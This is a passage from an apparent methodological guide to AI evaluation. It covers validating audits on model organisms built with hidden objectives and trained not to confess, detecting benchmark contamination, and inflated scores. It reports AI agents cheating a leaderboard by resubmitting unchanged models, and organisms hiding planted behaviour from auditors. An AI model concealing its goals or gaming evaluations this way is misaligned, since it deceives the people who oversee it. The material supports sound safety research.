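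Many methods have been tested only on models similar to those used to build them, which is easier than scoring a model outside the reference class. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) select representative items using the internal states of source models as well as their answers. They drew 10 source models at random, used the remaining 80 or more as targets, and repeated this 10 times. With 50 items from GSM8K, their average error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for a random sample of items. Because the split was random, this is a fair test for models like those already measured, but not for new releases.

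The team should therefore sort its 12 models by release date. It can build the suite with the oldest six and predict the next two, then repeat this with the oldest eight and the oldest ten. Several rounds are necessary because any one may fall in a period when little changes. For example, pairwise judging did well on mathematics in late 2024 and late 2025 but failed in early 2025.

If the six predictions miss by 0.7 units on average, the team should report a margin of about that size for the new model, even if the fitting software prints a standard error of 0.2. If no later model in these rounds was stronger than all its references, the team should add a split by ability, building with the weaker models and predicting the strongest.

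Holding out all of a developer's models tests how well the evaluation would work for a company that has no models in the class. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, did this when predicting scores on a science benchmark from scores on a coding benchmark. When the prediction used only other developers' models, the average error was 6.5 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 12.4 points for Anthropic's. A single average over random splits would have hidden that difference. Amin also checked five models released after the data were collected, and all five fell inside the 95% prediction interval. This was a weak test, however, because the interval extended 16 points either way. Most of the scores also came from the developers themselves.

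In the team's case, the new model's developer already has two releases in the reference class. If the team keeps those two for calibration, the split by date more closely matches the task of scoring the new model. If it excludes them, it should also hold out each developer's earlier models when it predicts that developer's later ones.

### Reporting a lower bound

If the new model solves every item, the team can still put a lower bound on its ability. A model that solves 200 out of 200 random items has a true success rate of at least 98.5%, with 95% confidence. If all 200 items have a difficulty of 0, this corresponds to an ability of at least 4.2 under the Rasch model. Solving only 50 items, all with a difficulty of 2, gives a higher bound of 4.8.

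Both numbers rely on the Rasch formula far above the range where the team has tested it. If the strongest reference model has an ability of 2, it is safer to report that the new model's ability is above 2 and that it solved every item. METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview is also a lower bound. A single number such as 4.9 would look more precise, but readers would probably use it to compare the model with others that are also beyond the scale.

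## Checking a behavioural test on models whose behaviour is known

Some evaluations test whether a model has a hidden property, such as a concealed objective or an undisclosed bias. Evaluators don't know the correct answer for a new model, but they can check the test on other models already known to have or lack the property. These models form the validation set, and evaluators compare the test's results with their labels ("has the property" or "doesn't").

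If the developer lets the team train copies of the new model, those copies can be among the labelled models, though the new model itself can't. A copy trained to favour one company's products has that bias whatever the original was like. Labelling a copy as unbiased is less certain, because a copy given only harmless extra training still has the bias if the original did.

### Building the set of labelled models

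The positive cases are usually model organisms, which researchers train or prompt to show a particular behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers installed each behaviour in some organisms by training on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each organism not to confess, which gives four organisms per behaviour. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each organism and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

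The investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every organism had a hidden behaviour. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. Such false positives are a real risk, because when the researchers altered organisms' internal activations to make them more honest, the organisms often claimed misalignment they didn't have.

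A validation set also needs models without the behaviour, and they should be as capable as the models trained to show it. If that training has made models worse at ordinary tasks, a test could separate them from untrained models by the quality of their answers alone. A good match is a model trained from the same base, for as long, on similar data that leaves out the behaviour.

The set should also cover several base models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed the same behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The training method that produced the most detectable organisms sometimes differed between the two.

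Finally, the team should design the test on some of the labelled models and check it on the others. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their investigator's tools on 12 organisms covering six behaviours. Their published averages appear to include those 12, which may make the tools look somewhat better than they are. The safest split puts all organisms with the same behaviour in the same group. If one flattering organism is used for design and another for checking, a test tuned to flattery will do well on both.

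### Hit rates, false alarms and the number of organisms

The hit rate is the share of positive cases that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. A test that flags 16 of 20 positive cases and 3 of 20 negative cases has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have the property. The test would flag 80 of those and 135 of the other 900, so only 37% of the flagged models would have it.

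Small sets leave a lot of uncertainty even when the test makes no mistakes. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of detecting all n independent organisms is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Organisms, all detected | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
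| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

One miss among ten organisms raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 26% to 39%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so a test that flags none of ten negative cases could still have a false-alarm rate of 26%.

The team learns less from organisms that share a base model, because a test that works on one will probably work on the others. The correction for related models roughly estimates how much less. If ten organisms come from two bases, five from each, and results within a base have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 3.3 independent organisms and the bound rises to 59%. The team has to guess the correlation, since it can't be estimated from a test with no misses.

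Repeated runs don't make up for a narrow set of organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 16 times on each of 56 organisms, for 896 runs per tool. That gives a precise average for those organisms, but they cover only 14 behaviours in one base model.

### Whether the labels are right

A label records the behaviour that the builders tried to train into a model, but the training may have failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 organisms from AuditBench against an unmodified Qwen3 14B, using two criteria set in advance. An organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for how much more often it did so than the unmodified model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven organisms passed. If the other six lack their intended behaviours, a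 perfect test scored against all 13 labels would appear to have a hit rate of only 54%. The six may instead show the behaviours on prompts that the screening left out, or too weakly to pass.

Hidden knowledge is harder to label, because a model that lacks the knowledge isn't hiding it. The organisms in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) are meant to underperform on hard software vulnerabilities while retaining knowledge of them. None fully kept the ability to describe those vulnerabilities, partly because the original model couldn't find them reliably either.

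*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) ran a more thorough check. It trained models to please a particular authority, asked each model directly which authority it served, and then scored the model's choices in scenarios held back from training. The two measures agreed, but the scenarios resembled the training data, so this doesn't show that the objective carries over to unfamiliar situations.

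A model organism can show the right behaviour and still be a poor stand-in for a real model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposes three criteria for a model organism: it should show the behaviour, keep the base model's general capability, and produce natural outputs. The paper splits these criteria into five measures and checks which ones 11 earlier works had reported.

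| Measure | How to test it | Earlier works reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often it appears with its trigger present, and with the trigger removed | 11, at least for the basic rate |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on general and specialist questions | 4 |
| Chat quality | A model's marks for ordinary conversations | None fully, 4 in part |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a model can tell the organism's written reasoning from the base model's | 1 fully, 1 in part |
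| Natural activations | Whether the average change in activations reveals what the training was about | 1 fully, 2 in part |

The count slightly understates the checks in some of these works. It includes only the behaviour rate for AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery*, but AuditBench also checks instruction-following, and *The Model Organism Lottery* includes a basic coherence check on some of its organisms' outputs.

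The neglected measures can reveal serious damage to model organisms. Wang and colleagues tested 80 organisms from Pando, a public suite of models with hidden decision rules, such as a rule for when to buy a car. The organisms kept 86% of the base model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. In another suite, two organisms each showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself.

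Such damage also affects how well detection tools seem to work. The logit lens translates a model's internal activations into words. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, it revealed more about the planted behaviour in those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), so damaged organisms could make the tool look worse than it is. But the direction isn't consistent. In a set of medical organisms with planted biases, a similar tool revealed less about those biased by patients' gender if their chat quality was higher, but more about those biased by race if their medical accuracy was higher.

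Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. A builder who optimised for the five measures could produce organisms that score well without being realistic, but the measures are still useful for rejecting badly damaged organisms.

### A scoring rubric tested on five versions of one model

Prompting a model is much cheaper than training one. In May 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues spent $1.47 on a prompt-based check of whether their rubric for emotional support measured what it was meant to (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five sets of instructions: follow good practice, always refuse and refer the user to a crisis line, agree with everything, give facts without empathy, or push advice. Each version took part in ten conversations, which a judge scored on seven scales.

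The good-practice version came first on all seven scales. The researchers call this result nearly tautological, since they had told that version to do well on every scale. They put more weight on their 16 predictions about how particular versions would compare on particular scales, 13 of which were correct. Coin flips would get at least 13 right about 1% of the time, but the predictions overlap, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

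All three failures involved the version that always refused. Huang and colleagues had expected it to score well for holding back advice and for safety, but it scored 2.0 and 2.1 out of 10. They count this in the rubric's favour, because the rubric penalises abrupt referrals. The rubric's wording supports them, but they made the argument after seeing the scores and hadn't registered their predictions beforehand. This weakens the check, because failed predictions can then count as support for the rubric as well as confirmed ones.

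The version told to agree with everything was also told to give advice on every turn, yet it scored 7.0 for restraint in giving advice. Either it didn't follow the instruction to give advice, or the rubric failed to capture the advice it gave. Counting how often it gave advice would help show which.

The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for its own style probably wouldn't change the order of five versions of itself, but the check can't show how models that write differently would score on the rubric. Prompted organisms can also be less precise than trained ones. The prompted organisms built by Szablewski and colleagues showed their planted behaviour in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated prompts, compared with at most 1% for the organisms they trained directly.

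### Detection depends on how the organism was made

A test's hit rate can depend heavily on how researchers make the organisms. In AuditBench, the investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on organisms trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% on those trained on conversations and given the stronger training. A set with equal numbers of both would give a hit rate of about 37%, and a set with five times as many of the easier kind would give about 46%, so the team should report the hit rate for each kind separately.

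Some of this gap could arise because some organisms show their behaviour more often than others. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the training until organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The planted behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 organisms with seven training methods, then trained 96 more on the outputs of other organisms (distillation).

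One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using it identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms but only 16.3% in the distilled ones. Changing the source of the training data also made a difference, but shuffling the same data made very little. Mixing in unrelated data, which some researchers recommend to make organisms more realistic, sometimes made detection harder and sometimes easier.

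### Whether the results carry over to natural cases

A team that validates a test on organisms hopes the test will also catch behaviour that nobody planted. If the test uses only a model's answers, there is a good argument that it should. When two models give the same answers, such a test must give both the same result, whether a developer planted the behaviour or it arose in ordinary training. But the answers have to match on every prompt in the test, including those unrelated to the behaviour. The argument doesn't apply to tests that use activations, because different activations can produce the same answers.

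The main objection is that planted behaviour is too easy to find. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour that arises more diffusely may be harder to detect. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) adds that fine-tuned model organisms often contradict themselves when researchers repeat a question, while frontier models rarely do, and suggests that many common organisms are broken. A test could detect that inconsistency instead of the planted behaviour.

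The best evidence for the objection comes from an experiment closer to natural training. Szablewski and colleagues worked the planted behaviour into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used, then reran that stage of training. The resulting model organisms were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and with a second tool that amplifies the changes made by training. However, the behaviours were harmless, the models had about a billion parameters, and one tool, the logit lens, gave a different result for the preference for Italian food.

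None of these experiments measures a hit rate on natural cases. To measure one, the team would need models with an independently confirmed flaw that nobody planted, such as older releases whose problems came to light in use. A few of these belong in the set if the team can still run them. Until the set has enough of them, a high hit rate on organisms shows that a test can work, but probably overestimates the rate on natural cases. A low hit rate on undamaged organisms is a good reason not to rely on the test.

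### When a test guides training

Suppose a developer uses the earlier test, with its 80% hit rate and 15% false-alarm rate, to decide which of 1,000 candidate models to keep. The developer keeps 20 of the 100 models with the property and 765 of the other 900. This usefully lowers the share with the property from 10% to 2.5%, but the test can't then serve as an independent check on the 785 models kept. If repeated runs give the same result, it will miss all 20 that have the property, whatever its hit rate was on the organisms.

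Training a model until it passes is riskier still, because the training may remove the signs the test detects and leave the rest of the behaviour in place. The 2.5% figure would then no longer hold.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 shows how to keep some tests out of these decisions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers held back another benchmark, leaving it out of the agents' instructions and using the operating system to block the agents from reading it. They also held back Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

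Such precautions matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each behaviour. If all 150 were equally good and the scores had a random error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Of the 39 methods the researchers confirmed as cheating, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score.

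The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Chen and colleagues point out that this made it a validation set in the machine-learning sense, meaning data used to help select a model. The researchers had not used Petri to make the choice, so it served as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on Petri for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

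A later experiment used Petri's score as the target instead. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to raise that score. The best attempt reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many scores on the measure being optimised. A fair comparison would need another behavioural test that the search hadn't used.

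As in the main experiments, the team can reserve one behavioural test, checked on its own organisms, until the developer has finished training the new model. If the developer retrains the model because of the result, that test has become part of development, and the team needs a different test for the retrained model.

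## Detecting overlap between test items and training data

If the team's 200 set-aside items came from a public website, the new model and some of the reference models may have trained on them. If three of the 12 reference models have memorised an item's answer and the other nine each have a 40% chance of solving it, the expected pass rate is 55%, and the item will look easier than it is.

### Five types of contamination

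Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to the defences that fail to stop it.

| Type | Example | A defence that fails | A defence that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A developer's web crawl picks up the questions and answers | Deleting exact copies, if paraphrases remain | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | A private genomics test uses published case reports that the model has read | Keeping the items private | Controlling which sources the items come from |
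| Temporal | An item asks the model to predict a disease gene from older evidence, but the model has read about the discovery | Controlling the sources, because they predate the discovery | Asking about things still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | A new word problem follows a template that is common in training data | Writing the items after training ended | Changing names and numbers and comparing the scores |
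| Acquired | An agent searches the web during the test and finds the question with its answer | All of the above | Isolating the system and reading its transcripts |

Direct contamination includes paraphrases and translations of test items, since keeping the items private would have prevented those too. They can matter as much as exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

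They claim that a private test set closes only the first of the five routes. That is right for derivative, temporal and distributional contamination if "private" just means secret. But if a team writes the items from its own unpublished experiments, the model can't have read the results anywhere, so the set would also close the second and third routes.

The claim is too strong for acquired contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) define the web-search version as finding a page that contains the question, or a near-duplicate, together with its answer. No such page exists for an unpublished item. Angulo and colleagues themselves write that a held-out set is compromised once it is reachable online, which implies some protection until then. An agent could still find the source document or an answer file left in the test environment.

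Prior knowledge also isn't always contamination. A model that has read the case reports has an unfair advantage on a test of reasoning from evidence, but not on a test of medical knowledge. Angulo and colleagues accept this. They have not yet tried their five types on a broad set of known contamination cases, but they asked two outside coders to apply the types to published evaluations. The coders agreed poorly on when the acquired type applied.

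### Searching the training data

Developers can compare test items directly with their training data, and so can anyone working with a model whose training data is public. The usual method is to search for word sequences of a fixed length, called n-grams, that appear in both. For example, this invented 20-word item contains eight different 13-word sequences and thirteen different 8-word sequences: "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells all but 9 of them. How many sheep does the farmer have left?"

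| Training text | Shared 13-word sequences | Shared 8-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 8 of 8 | 13 of 13 |
| A copy with "these" instead of "them" | 0 of 8 | 5 of 13 |
| "The farmer buys 12 sheep and loses 3 on the way home. How many sheep does the farmer have left?" | 0 of 8 | 1 of 13 |

With a match length of 13 words, the developer misses a copy in which one word has changed, because a single change in the right place can hide any item of up to 25 words. With a length of 8, a single change can hide only items of up to 15 words, so the developer finds the altered copy. But the shorter length also matches an unrelated problem that happens to end with the same question.

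Very short sequences match almost everything. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a filter for malicious prompts, first compared sequences of four characters. This removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows, so the paper switched to sequences of three words. Longer sequences don't solve the problem for short items, because a text shorter than a 13-word sequence has to match as a whole. In one part of the code-search benchmark in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), 46 questions also appeared in the training data. All 46 were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array".

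The right length also depends on the material. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a system that writes formal mathematical proofs, uses 10 words for ordinary language and 5 for proof code. It also compares the logical structure of theorems, so renaming the variables doesn't hide a copy. Ordinary prose has no equally reliable structure to compare.

Many matches are harmless. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, the developers found 111,089 matching lines in one body of training data and removed 15,689 after review. The other 95,400 matched only text that doesn't identify a test item, such as Quranic verses and standard instructions. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flags a document for a single shared sequence of 13 words, which can include harmless matches, so it treats its counts as upper bounds on leakage. These bounds apply only to word-for-word copies, since the counts don't include paraphrases.

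### Weighting rare words

Developers can reduce the number of harmless matches by giving rare sequences more weight. The usual formula gives a sequence that occurs in d of N documents the weight log(N/d). In a collection of a million documents, a sequence found in 10 of them has a weight of 11.5, and one found in 100,000 has a weight of 2.3. The stock question about the sheep would then add little to the score.

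Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, combine such weights in one formula:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

Yang and colleagues measure overlap using five-word sequences. They count an item as contaminated if its overlap score is at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone is at least 0.5. A document that copies a whole question without its answer scores 0.75, just under the 0.8 threshold, so whether the item counts as contaminated depends on the extra rules and manual checks they apply to borderline cases.

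*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a much larger scan. The developers split each item into a question, an answer and a passage, if it had one. They searched every training document for matching sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words), extended each match as far as it went, and scored it, giving rare sequences more weight. Short items had to match more closely than long ones. The developers counted a document as contaminated if it scored 0.85 or more.

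The scan covered 208 benchmarks, but the developers removed contamination for only the 18 on which they report results, which make up 27 of the 208 entries in their list. They deleted 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. About 85% of the matches were with two related benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A team that tests these models on any of the other 181 entries can't assume that the developers removed those test items from the training data.

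The highest share of contaminated documents in any of the data sets was 0.026%, but evaluators need to know the share of test items that leaked, which could be far higher. For example, the scan found 5,218 matches with GSM8K's 1,319 test items, spread over 966 documents. Every item could have appeared about four times, or a few hundred items could have appeared many times. The developers have published most of the training data, so other people can count how many items leaked.

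### Searching for paraphrases

To find reworded items, developers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a search. The developers cut test questions and training prompts into overlapping pieces and compared every pair of pieces. If the highest similarity was at least 0.75, or if at least half of the question's word sequences also appeared in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether the prompt was contaminated. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, followed by a model's judgement and a human check. They counted a training example as overlapping only if it had the same meaning as the test item and tested the same thing.

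The judgement step is necessary because two independent questions about the same topic can be very similar. It also adds a lot of work to the search, which is probably why both groups describe it only for the later stages of training, where there is less data. Paraphrases in the far larger web crawl can still go undetected.

### Using the model's probabilities

If a developer keeps its training data secret but lets users see the probability the model assigns to a text, a team can look for signs of memorisation. The two main methods date from before 2025.

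Membership inference compares a model's loss on the test items with its loss on similar text that it can't have been trained on. Loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each next word. Suppose a rule based on loss flags 30% of the items a model was trained on and 10% of the others. The rule is too weak to judge any single item, but it can help detect overlap across a whole test set. With 500 items, it would flag about 50, give or take 7, for a model trained on none of them, and about 70 for a model trained on 100 of them.

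The false-alarm rate is hard to know. If it were 14% rather than 10%, a clean model would also produce 70 flags. To measure it, the team needs unseen text that matches the items in style, topic and difficulty. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, point out that low loss does not necessarily mean memorisation. They treat low loss as evidence of possible exposure that is hard to interpret, and look for reproduced text instead.

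The item-order test needs no comparison text. Most benchmarks come as a file whose items are in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. The team computes the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order would be the most probable of the 100 about 1% of the time. The test doesn't work if the order isn't arbitrary, for instance if the items are sorted by topic. It is also unlikely to detect items that entered the training data one at a time.

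### Using only what the model writes

For many models, a team can see only the answers. One method is to give the model the first half of an item and check whether it writes the second half word for word. This works best for long, unusual items. A model could complete the question about the sheep without having seen it, and Qin and colleagues note that a match can have other explanations whenever part of the question is supplied.

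Some benchmark authors put a canary string in their files, a long random code that nobody could guess. A model that reproduces the code must have trained on some text that contained it. According to a second-hand account on the blog tianpan.co (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4 reproduced the code from BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark. Even if this is confirmed, the models may have seen only a web page that quoted the code, not the test items.

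A third method applies to agents, whose tasks often come with hidden tests that check details the instructions don't mention. If an agent states one of these details as though it were in the instructions, the detail may have been in its training data. Qin and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, repeating an earlier probe by Schaeffer and Räuker. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden test checks.

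They ran each task once and used an automatic judge to look for hidden rules in what the model wrote.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions, with the start of its reasoning written for it | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

A model could guess some of these rules, since music textbooks give standard vocal ranges, and the judge can make mistakes. If the older model never saw the tests, its 6 of 66 tasks give a rough estimate of how many results come from guessing or judge errors. The newer model's 34 tasks are much harder to explain this way. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that Kimi K3.1 kept following an old rule after they edited a task file to contradict it, which a model that was only guessing would have no reason to do. Their report has not been peer reviewed.

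This matters for the ranking because Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, according to IT之家's October news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The probe can't show how many of those points came from prior exposure to the tests.

### Four base models that continue the test

Qin and colleagues' main experiment tests base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it after the answer. The researchers instead let four models keep writing up to a length limit on 20 benchmarks. They compared the extra text with the rest of the same test set, ignoring any item already in the prompt.

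An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options or other context, and the reference answer. The wording had to match exactly, though capitalization and spacing could differ. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution rather than write a different program that worked.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
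|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The matches from ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, are hard to explain unless its training data included test items. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote the next four in their published order, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. When it continued from one question in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches. Reproducing items in order suggests that the training data contained a copy of the test file, and the item-order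 test would probably have detected it too. This doesn't show that anyone at Baidu put the file there on purpose. *K2-Horizon* lists public data sets that include test items as one way that benchmarks get into training data by accident.

The last row of the table gives Qin and colleagues' Anti-Hack score. They run the benchmark normally, mark every leaked item as wrong, and still divide by the total number of items. By this score, ERNIE drops from first place to last. Baidu had compared its model with the same three rivals when it released the weights on 5 November 2026, according to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*.

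### Reading the adjusted score

The adjusted score can be far too low because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only about 20% of the items could still earn credit, and ERNIE solved about 86% of those. That is close to the full GSM8K scores of DeepSeek's model (84%) and Hy3 (85%), so 17.2% is a very poor measure of ERNIE's arithmetic.

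The same calculation gives a different result for GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE solved about 76% of the leaked items and 50% of the rest, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set. ERNIE's lead therefore seems to come from the leaked items. The comparison is rough, since the leaked items may be easier and the rest may include undetected leaks.

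The leak count is best read as a lower bound, because the strict matching rule is likely to miss some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and some of its reference solutions differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the reference solution, probably because it had memorised the original solutions. Its adjusted score is 3.7% on HumanEval but 78.7% on HumanEval+. Leaks could also go undetected because the models' output length was limited and an item could appear only if something in the prompt led to it.

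It isn't a strict lower bound, though. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models matched 13% to 14% of the items. Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still mark the matched items as wrong in the adjusted average. WinoGrande alone accounts for more than a third of the points that DeepSeek's model and Hy3 lose, so those two models probably have less leakage than their small losses suggest.

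The adjusted order of the four models stays the same under a looser rule that counts a matching question alone as a leak, although ERNIE's average falls further, to 60.93. The study is a preprint from November 2026, and other groups have had little time to check it. None of the four developers seems to have published a reply. IT之家's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源*, which covers Baidu's release of a further-trained version on 24 November, doesn't mention the leaks.

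### What a negative result shows

| Method | If the team finds nothing | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | The data searched probably has no long exact copies | It contains paraphrases or translations, or the copies are in other data |
| Semantic search | The data searched probably has no close paraphrases | A paraphrase fell below the threshold, or the judge rejected it |
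| Membership inference | The model probably hasn't memorised a large share of the items | It has memorised a few, or the comparison text was unsuitable |
| Item order | The model probably hasn't memorised the file in its published order | It saw the items shuffled or scattered |
| Completion and continuation | The model doesn't recite the items when prompted in this way | It knows the answers but doesn't recite the questions |
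| Canary string | The model doesn't reproduce the code | Somebody copied the items without the code, or the developer deleted it |
| Hidden rules | The model doesn't state the rules | It follows them without stating them |

When a search finds no overlap, that result applies only to the material the developer compared. *Tmax* (2026), which describes data for training agents, reports no 13-gram overlap with two benchmarks. The search compared only task descriptions, so it could have missed shared solutions or tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports filtering its training data against only four in-house test sets. A later check of other benchmarks found 27.1% overlap with a Russian one, including 200 exact matches.

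All these methods check for direct contamination. A developer could get a negative result from every one of them for a private genomics test, even if the model had been trained on all the case reports the test was based on.

A negative result is also stronger evidence when the method has a higher hit rate, which the team can measure in the same way as for a behavioural test. If the developer agrees, it can train a copy of the model on some spare items, mixed into other data, and the team can count how many of them the method detects. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the suite leaked, and the method never raises a false alarm. A negative result lowers that chance to about 5% if the method detects 95% of leaks, but only to 37.5% if it detects 40%.

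## Estimating how much overlap inflates a score

Suppose the developer finds 50 of the team's 200 set-aside items in the new model's training data. The model solves 45 of those 50 and 105 of the other 150, so it scores 75% overall. The leak raised this score only if the model solved items it would otherwise have failed.

If s is the share of items that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on them, and p is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak, then

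inflation = s × (m − p).

Here s is 0.25 and m is 0.9. The leak added nothing if p is also 0.9, and 10 points if p is 0.5. Marking every leaked item as wrong, as in the adjusted score for ERNIE, amounts to assuming that p is zero. Nobody can observe p, so the team has to estimate it from other items.

### Comparing seen and unseen items

The easiest estimate sets p to 70%, the model's accuracy on the 150 unseen items. The inflation is then 0.25 × 20, or 5 points.

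This estimate is probably too high, because items that many websites copy may be well known and easier than the rest. The team can check this with reference models released before anyone published the items. If those models solve 62% of the seen items and 50% of the unseen ones, the seen items are 12 points easier. That difference accounts for 12 of the 20 points, and the estimated inflation falls to 2 points. With so few items, the 95% margin on the 20-point gap is about 11 points, which is more than the remaining 8, so the true inflation could easily be zero.

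Undetected leaks among the 150 "unseen" items bias the estimate the other way, because they make the gap too small.

### Brain scans that kept their score

Medical imaging provides an extreme example of this second bias. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda et al., 2026) audited three public collections of brain scans. In the most widely used collection, 460 test images (28.8% of the test set) had a near-identical copy in the training set. The researchers trained nine types of image classifier on the training set and scored each on the test set with and without those 460 images. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, changed by less than one percentage point on average.

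The remaining test images weren't independent of the training data either. Of the test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from a patient who also had scans in the training set. The collection also combines several sources with different shares of tumour cases, so a classifier might learn to recognise the source instead of the tumour. A program that used only file properties, such as image size and compression settings, separated tumour from no-tumour files with 95.9% balanced accuracy.

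The classifiers couldn't see those file properties, so the 95.9% shows how closely source and diagnosis are linked but doesn't show how the classifiers worked. Even so, a link that close means the unchanged score offers no reassurance. The same problem could arise in a language suite if a team deletes one leaked question about a passage but keeps nine others about it. Evaluators need new patients from other hospitals, or new passages, to find out what such a model has learned.

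### A fresh twin

A twin is a new, unpublished set of items written to match the original's style and difficulty. Because the twin is unpublished, a model's score on it is roughly what the model would have scored on the original without leaks.

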